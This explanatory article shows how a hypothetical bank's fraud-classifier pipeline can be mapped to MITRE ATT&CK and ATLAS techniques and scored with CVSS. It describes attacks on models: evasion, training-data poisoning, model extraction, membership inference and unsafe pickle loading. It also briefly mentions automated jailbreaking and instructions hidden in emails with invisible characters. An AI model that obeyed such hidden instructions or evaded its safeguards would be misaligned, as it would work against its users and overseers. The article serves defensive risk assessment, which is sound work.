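# Using MITRE ATT&amp;CK techniques and CVSS scores to quantify risk in machine-learning pipelines

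## ATT&amp;CK, CVSS and the parts of a machine-learning pipeline

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles it from real intrusions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of a single software flaw on a scale from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident response teams around the world. Security teams came to rely on both tools while defending conventional networks, and many now want to use them on machine-learning systems as well.

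A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A hypothetical bank uses one to spot fraudulent card payments and retrains it every week. The model is a classifier, meaning it sorts inputs into categories, here "fraud" and "legitimate". The bank's security team has to decide which of five findings to deal with first: a flaw in the server that stores the models, an unsafe way of loading model files, and three attacks on the model itself (evasion, model extraction and poisoning of the training data).

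### The stages of the pipeline

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of data stores, jobs and services that collects data, trains a model and serves its predictions. At the bank, a nightly job collects the data by copying the day's card payments into a data store, with the amount, merchant, country and time of each. Somebody then has to label each payment with the right answer. The bank gets most of these answers from customers who dispute a charge and from the investigators who look into the dispute. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, then writes the model to a file.

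That file goes to the model registry, a server that stores every version of the model and a record of how the bank made it. The serving system fetches the approved version from the registry, loads it and gives each incoming payment a fraud score in a fraction of a second. If the score is above some threshold, the bank blocks the payment. Monitoring compares these decisions with the disputes that arrive later, so that staff notice when the model starts to miss fraud. Fraudsters change their habits, so the bank retrains the model every week on newer payments.

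The loop lets someone without access to the bank's servers influence what the model learns, simply by making payments. If a fraudulent payment gets past the classifier and the cardholder never notices it, the payment enters the next training set with the label "legitimate".

Two of the five findings, the registry bug and unsafe model loading, are flaws in the pipeline's conventional software. The registry is an ordinary server. Unsafe loading is slightly more specific to machine learning, because some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code as well as parameters, and that code runs on any machine that opens the file. An attacker who can put a doctored file in the registry can then run commands on the serving machine.

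### Four attacks on a trained model

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, when a fraud classifier blocks a £900 payment on a stolen card, the thief splits it into six smaller payments at a supermarket, and the classifier passes them all.

Poisoning means changing the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A gang might run hundreds of small, honest-looking payments through a merchant it controls, and dispute none of them. After a few rounds of retraining, the model treats that merchant as safe, and the gang starts charging stolen cards there.

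In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it. Suppose a dishonest merchant can see the fraud score for each payment it submits. It submits tens of thousands of varied payments, records the scores, and trains its own model on the results, producing a copy that can be useful even if it is imperfect.

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. If the classifier gives an unusually confident answer for a specific payment to a clinic, an outsider may conclude that the payment took place and that the cardholder was there. This breaches the cardholder's privacy even though nobody opened the data store.

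One attack can make another easier. A fraudster with an extracted copy of the classifier can test evasions on it offline, thousands at a time, and send the bank only the ones that work. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging*, an entry on preparing attacks against models, says more generally that attackers can do some of this work offline with stand-in models, which makes it hard to counter. None of the four attacks requires a programming error. The classifier can run exactly as its developers wrote it and still pass the thief's six payments, which is a large part of why such attacks are awkward to score.

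### How ATT&CK and ATLAS arrange attacker behaviour

ATT&CK is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at a given step. In Initial Access, for example, the attacker wants a first foothold. Each column lists techniques for achieving its goal, and every technique has its own identifier. T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, is a technique under Initial Access, and an attack on the bank's registry would be an instance of it if the registry faced the internet. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Phishing is T1566, and phishing with a malicious attachment is T1566.001. The columns roughly follow the order of an intrusion, from scouting the target to doing the damage, though a real attacker may skip some or return to others.

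MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". Its entries describe behaviour and include software flaws only as something an attacker may use. There are good reasons for this. After a vendor fixes a flaw, the intruder who used it will probably look for another of the same sort, and T1190 covers both cases. Some techniques need no flaw. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is using Valid Accounts (T1078), and all the software involved may be working properly.

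MITRE's *Version History* lists ATT&CK releases from version 1.0 in January 2018, with a new major release about every six months in recent years. The current version is 20, released on 13 October 2026. It has separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems, but the Enterprise matrix is the one that matters for a bank's pipeline. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), Enterprise has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The same release added techniques that concern AI and an entry on a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

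Even so, ATT&CK offers little help with the thief who splits a payment into six. MITRE covers attacks of that sort in a companion catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens up. Several large banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, contributed to the latest additions.

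ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, it had imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. MITRE's current data still links tactics to their ATT&CK counterparts. For example, Resource Development, AML.TA0003 in ATLAS, is linked to TA0042 in ATT&CK. Two tactics are specific to ATLAS. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model or crafting deceptive inputs. AI Model Access covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, which CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls the central variable in such attacks. At the bank, a card thief learns only whether a payment went through, while an employee with a registry account can download the whole model.

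ATLAS is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 release. By August 2026, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) by the security company Expel, which takes its figures from MITRE. ATLAS now has a new release every month, so citations should include the date or release number.

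The two catalogues also differ in the evidence behind their entries, which matters when estimating risk. Since September 2025 ATLAS has graded each technique by maturity, and the grade "Feasible" applies where a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Criminals may never have tried some of these techniques. A technique's presence in ATT&CK is at least a sign that somebody has used it against a real victim, but in ATLAS one has to check the maturity grade first.

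The word "evasion" causes confusion because in machine learning it can mean fooling a classifier, whereas ATT&CK for years had a tactic called Defense Evasion, which meant hiding from security software. The April 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* records that the tactic was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but older documents use the old name.

### From weakness to vulnerability to score

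The most general catalogue of software flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of mistake. CWE-502, for example, is the mistake of rebuilding program objects from data that somebody untrusted may have written, which includes unsafe loading of model files. A weakness becomes a vulnerability when a particular product contains it and an attacker can exploit it to do harm. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives known vulnerabilities identifiers so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVSS then grades the vulnerability's severity.

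An old flaw in the MySQL database shows the whole sequence. The type of mistake is SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker inserts database commands into what should be plain data. This instance of it is CVE-2013-0375. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives it a base score of 6.4, which counts as "medium" (scores from 7.0 are "high" and from 9.0 "critical"). The score comes with a vector, a string of abbreviations that records the judgements behind it. For instance, the vector includes AV:N, which means that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. A formula turns the vector into the score, so analysts who agree on the vector will always get the same score.

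MITRE runs the CVE Program, largely with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software companies such as Microsoft, also write entries, assign identifiers and often supply a base score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copies each entry into its National Vulnerability Database, where for years its analysts added a second score and a list of affected products.

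That second step has partly broken down because of the number of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has given its full attention only to priority cases, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the numbering authority has provided one. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the priorities: flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-September 2026, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. A specialist machine-learning tool can easily fall outside NIST's priorities, so a bank that finds a flaw in its model registry may have only the vendor's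 score. If there is no score at all, the bank's own staff have to work one out.

Two versions of FIRST's CVSS are currently in use. Version 3.1 dates from 2019, remains common, and is used to score the bank's findings. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023. Both versions group their metrics, which are the individual judgements that go into a vector. The table follows the division of labour in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

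| Metric group | What it describes | Who supplies it | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user | Usually the vendor or another outside analyst | Can an attacker exploit the registry flaw without logging in? |
| Threat ("Temporal" in v3.1) | How far exploitation has progressed | The organisation that uses the software | Has anyone published working attack code? |
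| Environmental | The user's own defences, and how much the system matters to the user | The organisation that uses the software | Does the registry sit behind a firewall? |

Version 4.0 also has a Supplemental group, which gives context and never changes the score.

Most published scores are base scores, because an outside analyst cannot know what a particular user's network looks like. The other metric groups can change the score noticeably. If the MySQL database from the example sits on a network that nobody can reach from the internet, its score drops from 6.4 to 5.4. Environmental metrics can also raise a score in v3.1. FIRST advises users to rate the integrity requirement as "high" for any device that holds records of monetary transactions, which includes the bank's payment store.

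A score alone doesn't show which metrics were used to calculate it, so CVSS version 4.0 labels a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental metrics.

### Severity and risk

A base score measures a flaw's severity, which covers how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm that would do, regardless of who owns the system. Risk combines the likelihood of harm to a particular system with the size of that harm. Suppose the bank runs two copies of its registry software, one for the live fraud service and one on an isolated machine where new staff practise on made-up payments. A flaw in the software has the same base score on both, but the risk on the practice machine is close to nil.

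FIRST wrote in its guide to version 3.1 that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk", and explained that people were using base scores where they needed a fuller assessment. It repeated the warning for version 4.0. NIST states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

The confusion is understandable because some rules rely on the score alone. According to FIRST, the payment card industry's security standard adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants that process cards to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Such a rule is simple to audit, but it treats a flaw the same way on the practice machine as on the live registry.

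Machine-learning code relies heavily on software libraries, which are ready-made components, and the published score for a flaw in a library can differ greatly from the correct score for a particular system. FIRST tells analysts to score such a flaw for the reasonable worst case, since they cannot know how each product will use the library. If a product never calls the faulty function, the correct score for that product is 0. A scanner may therefore rate a library in the bank's training environment "critical" when no attacker could exploit the flaw there, so somebody has to check whether it is exploitable.

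The threat and environmental metrics close only part of the gap between a CVSS score and risk. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST suggests that a full CVSS-BTE score is "much closer to" risk. That seems fair, because such a score takes account of firewalls and known attacks. But it includes neither the probability that anyone will attack this bank nor a sum of money. FIRST excludes monetary losses, the number of customers affected, regulatory requirements and damage to reputation from CVSS, and for a fraud classifier those make up most of what the bank would want to know.

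There is also a limit to the arithmetic one can do with CVSS scores. To build version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and ranked them with the Elo method used to rate chess players. The scores come from that ranking, so a flaw that scores 8 is worse in the experts' judgement than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

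### Why teams use the two together

ATT&CK can help the bank's team describe an intrusion from start to finish, but it doesn't score techniques, so it doesn't show whether T1190 deserves more of the team's time than T1078. CVSS does provide scores, but FIRST designed it to rate one vulnerability at a time.

An example in FIRST's guide to version 3.1 shows how narrow that is. A web server has a flaw that lets anyone on the network read the administrator's password. The analyst must score this as a loss of confidentiality only, which gives 7.5, because nobody knows whether the attacker can use the password anywhere. That rule is sensible within CVSS, but an attacker who has the password will look for somewhere to use it. ATT&CK lists that next step as Valid Accounts, so a team that maps the attack will think to ask which of the bank's machines accept the password and whether the registry is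 one of them.

FIRST offers some guidance on chains, in which one exploit opens the way to the next, and lets analysts publish a combined score beside the separate ones. But this guidance covers only chains of vulnerabilities, and many steps in a real attack involve none. So a team uses ATT&CK and ATLAS to lay out the steps, and attaches CVSS scores to those that depend on a software flaw. For the bank, these scores cover the registry server and the unsafe loading of model files. The team can use ATLAS to place evasion, extraction and poisoning in the sequence, but ATLAS doesn't score them.

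## Listing the pipeline's components and matching attack techniques to them

The bank's team needs a list of the pipeline's parts, and of the people who can change each one, before it can match attack techniques to the pipeline. As a starting point, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets, meaning data, components and processes that need protection. It uses Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms as references.

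Unlike a research pipeline, in which a data scientist runs each step by hand on a single machine, a production pipeline has a model registry, a serving system and a feature store (a database of prepared model inputs). If the bank's team worked from a data scientist's sketch of the original experiment, the team could miss the components where most of its five findings lie.

### The bank's inventory

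The table fits the 15 assets to the bank.

| Assets | At the bank | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Data lake | The store of past card payments | Data engineers and the nightly copying job |
| Data extraction, data validation, data preparation | Jobs that select payments, check them for anomalies and clean them | Data engineers |
| Data labelling | Cardholders' disputes, investigators' findings and merchants' fraud reports | Cardholders, investigators and merchants |
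| Feature selection, feature store | The choice of model inputs, and the database that holds them | Data scientists and data engineers |
| Model training | The training cluster, a group of machines that retrains the model every week | Data scientists |
| Model, model repository | The model file and the internal registry | Data scientists and the training job |
| Offline evaluation, offline validation, online validation | Tests on past payments, then a trial on a small share of live ones | Data scientists |
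| Model serving | The scoring API | The engineers who run it |
| Performance monitoring | Comparison of the model's decisions with later disputes | Fraud analysts |

A feature is a value that the model takes as input, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour. The bank's feature store supplies features for both the weekly training and live scoring, so someone who tampers with it can affect both.

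Other programs request fraud scores through the scoring API. Its users are the bank's payment system and merchants who are customers of the bank. They send the details of a payment before accepting it and get the score back. The registry, by contrast, accepts connections only from the bank's internal network.

Some of the labels come from merchants, who can report payments that they believe to be fraudulent. The bank uses those reports in training.

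The 15 assets cover what a pipeline does but omit much of what it runs on. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) also counts passwords, access keys, code libraries, servers and firewalls as assets. The bank needs these in its inventory because two of its findings concern conventional software. For each row, the team should therefore note the machines, accounts and libraries involved, including each library's version number, which is needed to tell whether a newly published CVE applies.

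### What attackers can reach and what they know

An asset's exposure depends on the attacker. Bitton and colleagues describe attackers by 11 kinds of access and 8 kinds of knowledge. Access ranges from the whole pipeline, through the model or its training data, down to only being able to query the model. Knowledge ranges from every detail of the pipeline to a general idea of the model's task.

Query access is either score-based, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in its answer, or decision-based, where the attacker sees only the answer. At the bank, a merchant who calls the scoring API has score-based access, while a card thief has decision-based access.

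An attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it affect how they would attempt evasion. An attacker who knows everything about the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would shift the model's error, and then change the input in the direction that most increases the error. An attacker who sees the model's scores, or even just its yes-or-no decisions, can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs. An attacker with similar data can train a stand-in model, develop an evasion against it, and try that evasion on the real model. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task.

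When copying the classification into a spreadsheet, the names are more reliable than the codes. The list of knowledge types skips AK7 and labels knowledge of the data's statistical properties AK8, but the attack descriptions label it AK7.

A team that finds 19 categories unwieldy could begin with the four attackers in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025). They are an outsider who can only query the model, a collaborator with partial inside knowledge, an insider with full access, and a supply-chain attacker who tampers with a library or another component before it reaches the victim. The paper's example of a collaborator is a former contractor who can query a model and remembers part of its design. Most inventories would not include this person, because the bank would have closed the contractor's accounts.

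### Why writing to training data needs its own entry

Security tools usually describe a machine by its software, network connections and file permissions. Bitton and colleagues point out that this treats training data like any other file. Changing an ordinary file may do damage only on the machine that holds it, but an attacker who changes training data can influence the model's decisions and so extend the attack beyond that machine.

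The bank should therefore record "can write to the training data" separately from "can run code on the host", since an attacker can have either ability without the other. A merchant who submits false fraud reports changes the training data but can't run commands on the bank's machines. An intruder who takes over the serving machine can run any command there but may be unable to alter the records of past payments.

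It should also distinguish read access from write access. Bitton and colleagues' "training data access" covers both, but the difference matters for the attacks they describe. Reading some of the training data helps with membership inference, while poisoning requires write access. Tidjon and Khomh have a neater notation, with one scale for machines (no access, user access or full control) and another for data (no access, read or write). The next table applies the same idea to the bank.

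| Person | What they see of the model | Can they change training data? | Can they run code on a host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card thief | Whether a payment went through | A little, through payments that nobody disputes | No |
| Merchant with an API account | Fraud scores | Yes, through payments and fraud reports | No |
| Data engineer | Fraud scores | Yes, directly | Yes, on the machines that process data |
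| Intruder who exploits the registry flaw | The whole model | Not directly | Yes, on the serving machine, because it loads model files unsafely |

The last row depends on both the registry flaw and unsafe loading. Each would look less serious if the team had recorded it alone.

### Who could exploit the five findings

The flaw in the registry server lets anyone who can connect to it read and overwrite its files without logging in. The bank's firewall blocks connections from the internet, so the attacker must already be on the internal network. The attacker could be an employee or an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop.

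To exploit the unsafe loading of pickle files on the serving machine, an attacker has to get a doctored file into the registry. A data scientist could do this, and so could anyone who has a data scientist's password or exploits the registry flaw. If the bank ever builds on a downloaded model, that model's supplier could do it too.

Anyone with a stolen card number can attempt evasion. Model extraction is more practical for a merchant with an API account, because the API returns scores, which reveal more than approvals and refusals do. An intruder could also get the model by copying its file from the registry. Bitton and colleagues treat this theft as a separate attack that begins with a conventional break-in, and the bank should too. Limiting API queries would slow the merchant but not the intruder.

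An attacker can also poison the training set in more than one way. A gang can make payments through a merchant it controls, or the merchant can report honest payments as fraud. Neither method requires access to the bank's servers, but the records must pass the bank's checks to reach the training set. A data engineer, or someone with that engineer's password, can change the stored records directly. The poisoning attacks that Bitton and colleagues describe are closer to this direct route, because they assume the attacker can write to the training set.

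### Matching the findings to techniques

With this information, the team can look for the technique that describes what each attacker would do.

| Finding | ATT&CK techniques | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the registry server | T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services | None specific to AI |
| Unsafe loading of model files | T1078 Valid Accounts, if the attacker uses a stolen registry account; T1195 Supply Chain Compromise, if the file comes from a supplier; T1059.006 Python, when the hidden code runs | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise; AML.T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts |
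| Evasion | T1657 Financial Theft, for the outcome only | AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data; AML.T0015 Evade AI Model |
| Model extraction | T1078 Valid Accounts, if the merchant's API account is stolen | AML.T0040 AI Model Inference API Access; AML.T0024.002 Extract AI Model |
| Training-data poisoning | T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation, if the attacker alters stored records | AML.T0020 Poison Training Data |

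The architecture has to come first because the technique that matches a flaw depends on who can reach the component. The registry server doesn't face the internet, so an attacker would exploit it to move around inside the bank's network, which is T1210. If an engineer later opened the registry to outside contractors, the same flaw would match T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application).

Some attack steps match techniques in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. Suppose an intruder logs in with a data engineer's password and relabels 5,000 fraudulent payments as legitimate. ATT&CK describes this as Valid Accounts followed by Stored Data Manipulation, while ATLAS describes the relabelling as Poison Training Data. The ATT&CK entries point the team towards login records and file permissions, and the ATLAS entry is a reminder that the damage will appear only after the next weekly retraining. The team should list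 both identifiers for the relabelling on one line so that it doesn't count the same attack twice when ranking the risks.

Evasion is harder to express in ATT&CK. The thief who splits up a payment has no account on the bank's systems, exploits no software flaw and alters no stored data. The team can use ATT&CK to record that the thief stole money, but needs the Evade AI Model technique from ATLAS to record that the thief got past the classifier by changing the payments.

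This boundary may move, so the team should read the new AI techniques in ATT&CK's October 2026 release before it records a gap. Older entries are changing too. In a changelog, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense mentions attackers who use invisible text characters to hide instructions to AI systems in harmless-looking emails.

### Keeping the identifiers current

The table uses long-standing identifiers, and the team should look up each one in the current releases before relying on it. ATT&CK has already had a small update, version 20.1, since the October release. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, so a team can check a long table automatically. The list separates revoked entries, which another entry has replaced, from deprecated ones, which have no replacement. A release can also restore old entries, as the October release did with a technique for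 mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11.

Names and groupings change more often than identifiers. In 2022, Tidjon and Khomh used ATLAS names such as "ML Attack Staging" and "Evade ML Model", but MITRE has since replaced "ML" with "AI" in these names. An old ATT&CK mapping may place Valid Accounts under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE split in April 2026. It is safest to store the identifier with the release number and look up the name when needed.

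### From a CVE to a set of techniques

There is no direct way to convert a CVE into an ATT&CK technique, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a method for linking them. The analyst asks how the attacker exploits the flaw (the exploitation technique), what the attacker gains immediately (the primary impact), and what the attacker can do next with that gain (the secondary impact). The analyst then looks for an ATT&CK technique for each answer. An answer can have more than one technique, or none if the CVE entry has too little detail.

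For the registry flaw, the exploitation technique is Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210). The attacker can then overwrite model files, so the primary impact is Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001). The serving machine runs the attacker's code when it loads the altered file, so the secondary impact is Command and Scripting Interpreter: Python (T1059.006).

The bank has to work out that secondary impact itself, because an outside analyst who maps the CVE for every user of the registry software can't know that this bank loads its models unsafely. At another company that stores its models in a format that can't contain code, the attacker could still swap one model for another but couldn't take over the serving machine this way.

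The CVSS vector can help with the second question, because it records whether a flaw threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Foundjem and colleagues give an example from MLflow, an open-source tool that includes a model registry. The flaw, CVE-2024-3099, allowed two models to have effectively the same name. A language model first labelled it "model extraction", with a confidence of only 52%. GPT-4o, a more capable model, then reviewed the label and changed it to "model-repository poisoning". Its stated reasons were that the vector recorded some loss of integrity and availability but none of confidentiality, which made theft of the model unlikely, and that a user might receive the wrong model.

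On 200 hand-labelled CVEs, this second check raised the F1 score from 0.71 to 0.87. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system finds. The task was fairly easy, though, because it had only eight categories, whereas ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques. GPT-4o's reasoning on the MLflow flaw also refers to an ATLAS entry that doesn't exist, "IMP-T1645". Real ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML".

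### Which techniques dominate published attacks

Tidjon and Khomh tried to find out which techniques attackers favour by studying 89 attack scenarios, 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI) and 14 from research papers. ML Attack Staging, a preparatory tactic, was the most common, appearing 30 times, ahead of Impact with 21 and Resource Development with 15.

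These counts are limited evidence of what criminals do. Most of the news reports didn't contain enough detail to identify a tactic, and after removing duplicates the researchers could use only eight of them. Their table therefore covers 37 scenarios instead of 89. All 14 research papers count as examples of ML Attack Staging because researchers who study deceptive inputs have to make some.

Several of the 37 are also doubtful as attacks on machine learning. One paper, on Parseval networks, proposes a defence. One news report concerns the DAO hack, a theft from a blockchain investment fund that involved no trained model. In another, criminals cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million through a bank. They used AI to deceive people and did not attack a model, though the case is still relevant to banks. Even some of the ATLAS cases are exercises, such as the attack on Microsoft's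 Azure service, which the company's own security staff carried out.

The study lists testing, inference (the use of a trained model), training and data collection as the phases that attackers target most. The researchers based this ranking on the ATLAS descriptions, not on counts of attacks, by marking which of 12 tactics could affect each phase. They marked 11 each for testing and inference, 10 for training and 7 for data collection. The ranking shows where attacks are possible according to the catalogue, so the bank can use it to check an inventory but not to predict where attacks are likely.

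Another problem for a fraud team is that none of the scenarios involved gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are often used for data such as card payments. The most frequent targets were convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, with 11 scenarios. Tidjon and Khomh suggest that tree models are absent because many standard attacks need a gradient, and tree models don't have a usable one. A fraudster can still experiment with payments until one gets through, so the absence of published cases shouldn't reassure the bank much.

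The other half of the study covers software and is more useful for assessing the bank's conventional flaws. Tidjon and Khomh searched 854 machine-learning code repositories, 845 of them popular projects on GitHub, and found 226 CVEs. Only 11 of the GitHub projects yielded usable data. Denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stall, was the most widespread type of flaw, affecting six of those projects. Pickle caused four vulnerabilities across PyTorch, pandas, NumPy and a Microsoft tool called NNI, with an average severity of "critical". Unsafe loading is therefore a known problem in widely used software. The study can't show which projects are safest, because a project with few recorded CVEs may publish less about its flaws.

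In late 2025 Foundjem and colleagues published a successor with 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also used GPT-4o to extract techniques from more than 300 articles. The dominant techniques were quite different from the earlier ones and included automated jailbreaking, which gets a language model to ignore its safety rules, and hiding backdoors in image generators. These techniques affected pre-training and inference most, although the new paper's introduction repeats the 2022 list of phases.

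Research papers supplied 59% of the threats, compared with 16% of the original 89 scenarios. The change in techniques probably reflects what researchers were studying after chatbots became popular. The bank can learn little from it about the people who attack fraud classifiers, and would learn more from its own disputed payments.

### How well automated mapping works

Matching attack steps to techniques by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code, uses a language model to write out possible attacks step by step, and assigns an ATT&CK technique to each step.

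ThreatForest uses embeddings to match each attack step to an ATT&CK technique. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ThreatForest converts each attack step and every ATT&CK technique description this way, then picks the technique whose numbers are closest to the step's. Its embedding model, ATTACK-BERT, was already specialised in descriptions of attacks.

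Across seven sample applications, the system produced 1,683 mappings, of which only 29% were defensible. That share ranged from 20% for an application that handles scientific meetings to 44% for a chatbot. In one case, the step was only that an insider already had permission to use a database, but the system matched it to Serverless Execution, a technique for running code on cloud services.

ThreatForest was supposed to leave a step blank if no technique matched closely enough, but its threshold was so low that nearly every step got a technique. A stricter threshold would have left almost half the steps blank. According to Leo and colleagues, that would remove doubtful matches but wouldn't correct the ones that remained.

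They then gave the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole job in a single call and let it name techniques from memory. This time 63% of the mappings were defensible, and the model made up no identifiers. The single call cost $1.33 per application, compared with $7.78 for the full system, but it produced only 87 attack steps per application instead of about 240.

If each step had one technique, the single call would produce roughly 55 good mappings and 32 bad ones per application, and the full system would produce roughly 70 good and 170 bad. The single call's shorter list would be much less work for the bank's team to check, but it might omit a few important attacks.

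Language models also judged the mappings, so the results call for some caution. Three models rated each mapping, and a fourth could confirm or lower the result. The raters agreed with each other 90% of the time, and a judge from a different model family agreed with the panel on 12 of 14 mappings, a very small sample. The single call may have had an advantage because it used the same family of models as the panel, which could have shared its mistakes. Still, the same panel rated both methods, and the gap between 29% and 63% is large.

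Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. But for now it is reasonable to ask a strong model for a first draft and have someone who knows the pipeline check every line, including the ATLAS techniques, since the experiment tested only mappings to ATT&CK.

### Common errors in mapping

The easiest mistake is to list every technique that could conceivably apply. ThreatForest assigned an average of 89 different techniques to each of seven applications and covered every ATT&CK tactic in five of them, but most of the mappings were wrong. The bank can avoid this mistake by requiring each entry to name an asset, a person who could carry out the attack, and the access that person would need. Phishing, for example, belongs on the list if the team can say whose password would open the registry.

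Other teams record only the tactic. "Impact" could mean that a fraudster evades the classifier or that someone deletes the payment store, and the bank would respond very differently to each. Counts of tactics, including those in Tidjon and Khomh, have the same weakness. A tactic is fine as a heading in a report to managers, but whoever has to fix the problem needs the technique, or the sub-technique if there is one.

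The most serious error in a risk ranking is to treat a technique's presence in a catalogue as evidence that an attack is likely. The maturity grades in ATLAS help, and Cunningham (2026) lists a filter for them among ATLAS's recent additions. But even a technique that criminals have used elsewhere may be impractical at this bank. For instance, extraction through the scoring API depends on how many queries a merchant can send before someone notices, which the team can find out from the API's settings and logs.

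## Calculating CVSS scores for software flaws in the pipeline

The bank's team can use CVSS in the usual way to score the registry flaw and the unsafe loading of model files. For a version 3.1 base score, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Most values have a numerical weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score. The weights and formula below come from FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*.

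### The eight base metrics

| Metric | Question for the analyst | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What rights must the attacker already have on the vulnerable component? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if Scope is Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5) |
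| User Interaction (UI) | Does somebody else have to do something first? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the flaw harm components that a different authority controls? | Unchanged or Changed (no weight, but it alters the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much can the attacker read? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker change? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
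| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker put the component out of action? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Some of these values are broader than their names suggest. "Local" covers both an attacker at the keyboard and one who sends a malicious file and relies on somebody else to open it. Integrity impact would be "High" even if an attacker could overwrite only the live fraud model, because the consequence would be serious.

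Analysts assume the attacker has already found the flaw and knows how the target works, so an exploit that succeeds every time has Low complexity, however much skill it took to write. For the three impact metrics, FIRST counts only what the attacker gains. If the attacker can already read the registry's files and a flaw lets them write as well, the analyst scores Integrity and sets Confidentiality to None.

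### The formula

The calculation starts with an impact sub-score (ISS), which combines the three kinds of harm:

```
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
```

This has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, so each further kind of harm adds less than the one before. One High impact gives 0.56, two give about 0.81 and three give about 0.91.

The remaining steps depend on Scope:

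```
Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, Scope Changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score, if Impact is 0 or less  = 0
Base score, Scope Unchanged = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
Base score, Scope Changed   = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))
```

Roundup always goes up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A team that writes its own calculator can get wrong scores because many programming languages store 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3, which a simple round-up function would turn into 0.4. To avoid this, FIRST suggests multiplying by 100,000 and rounding to a whole number before rounding up.

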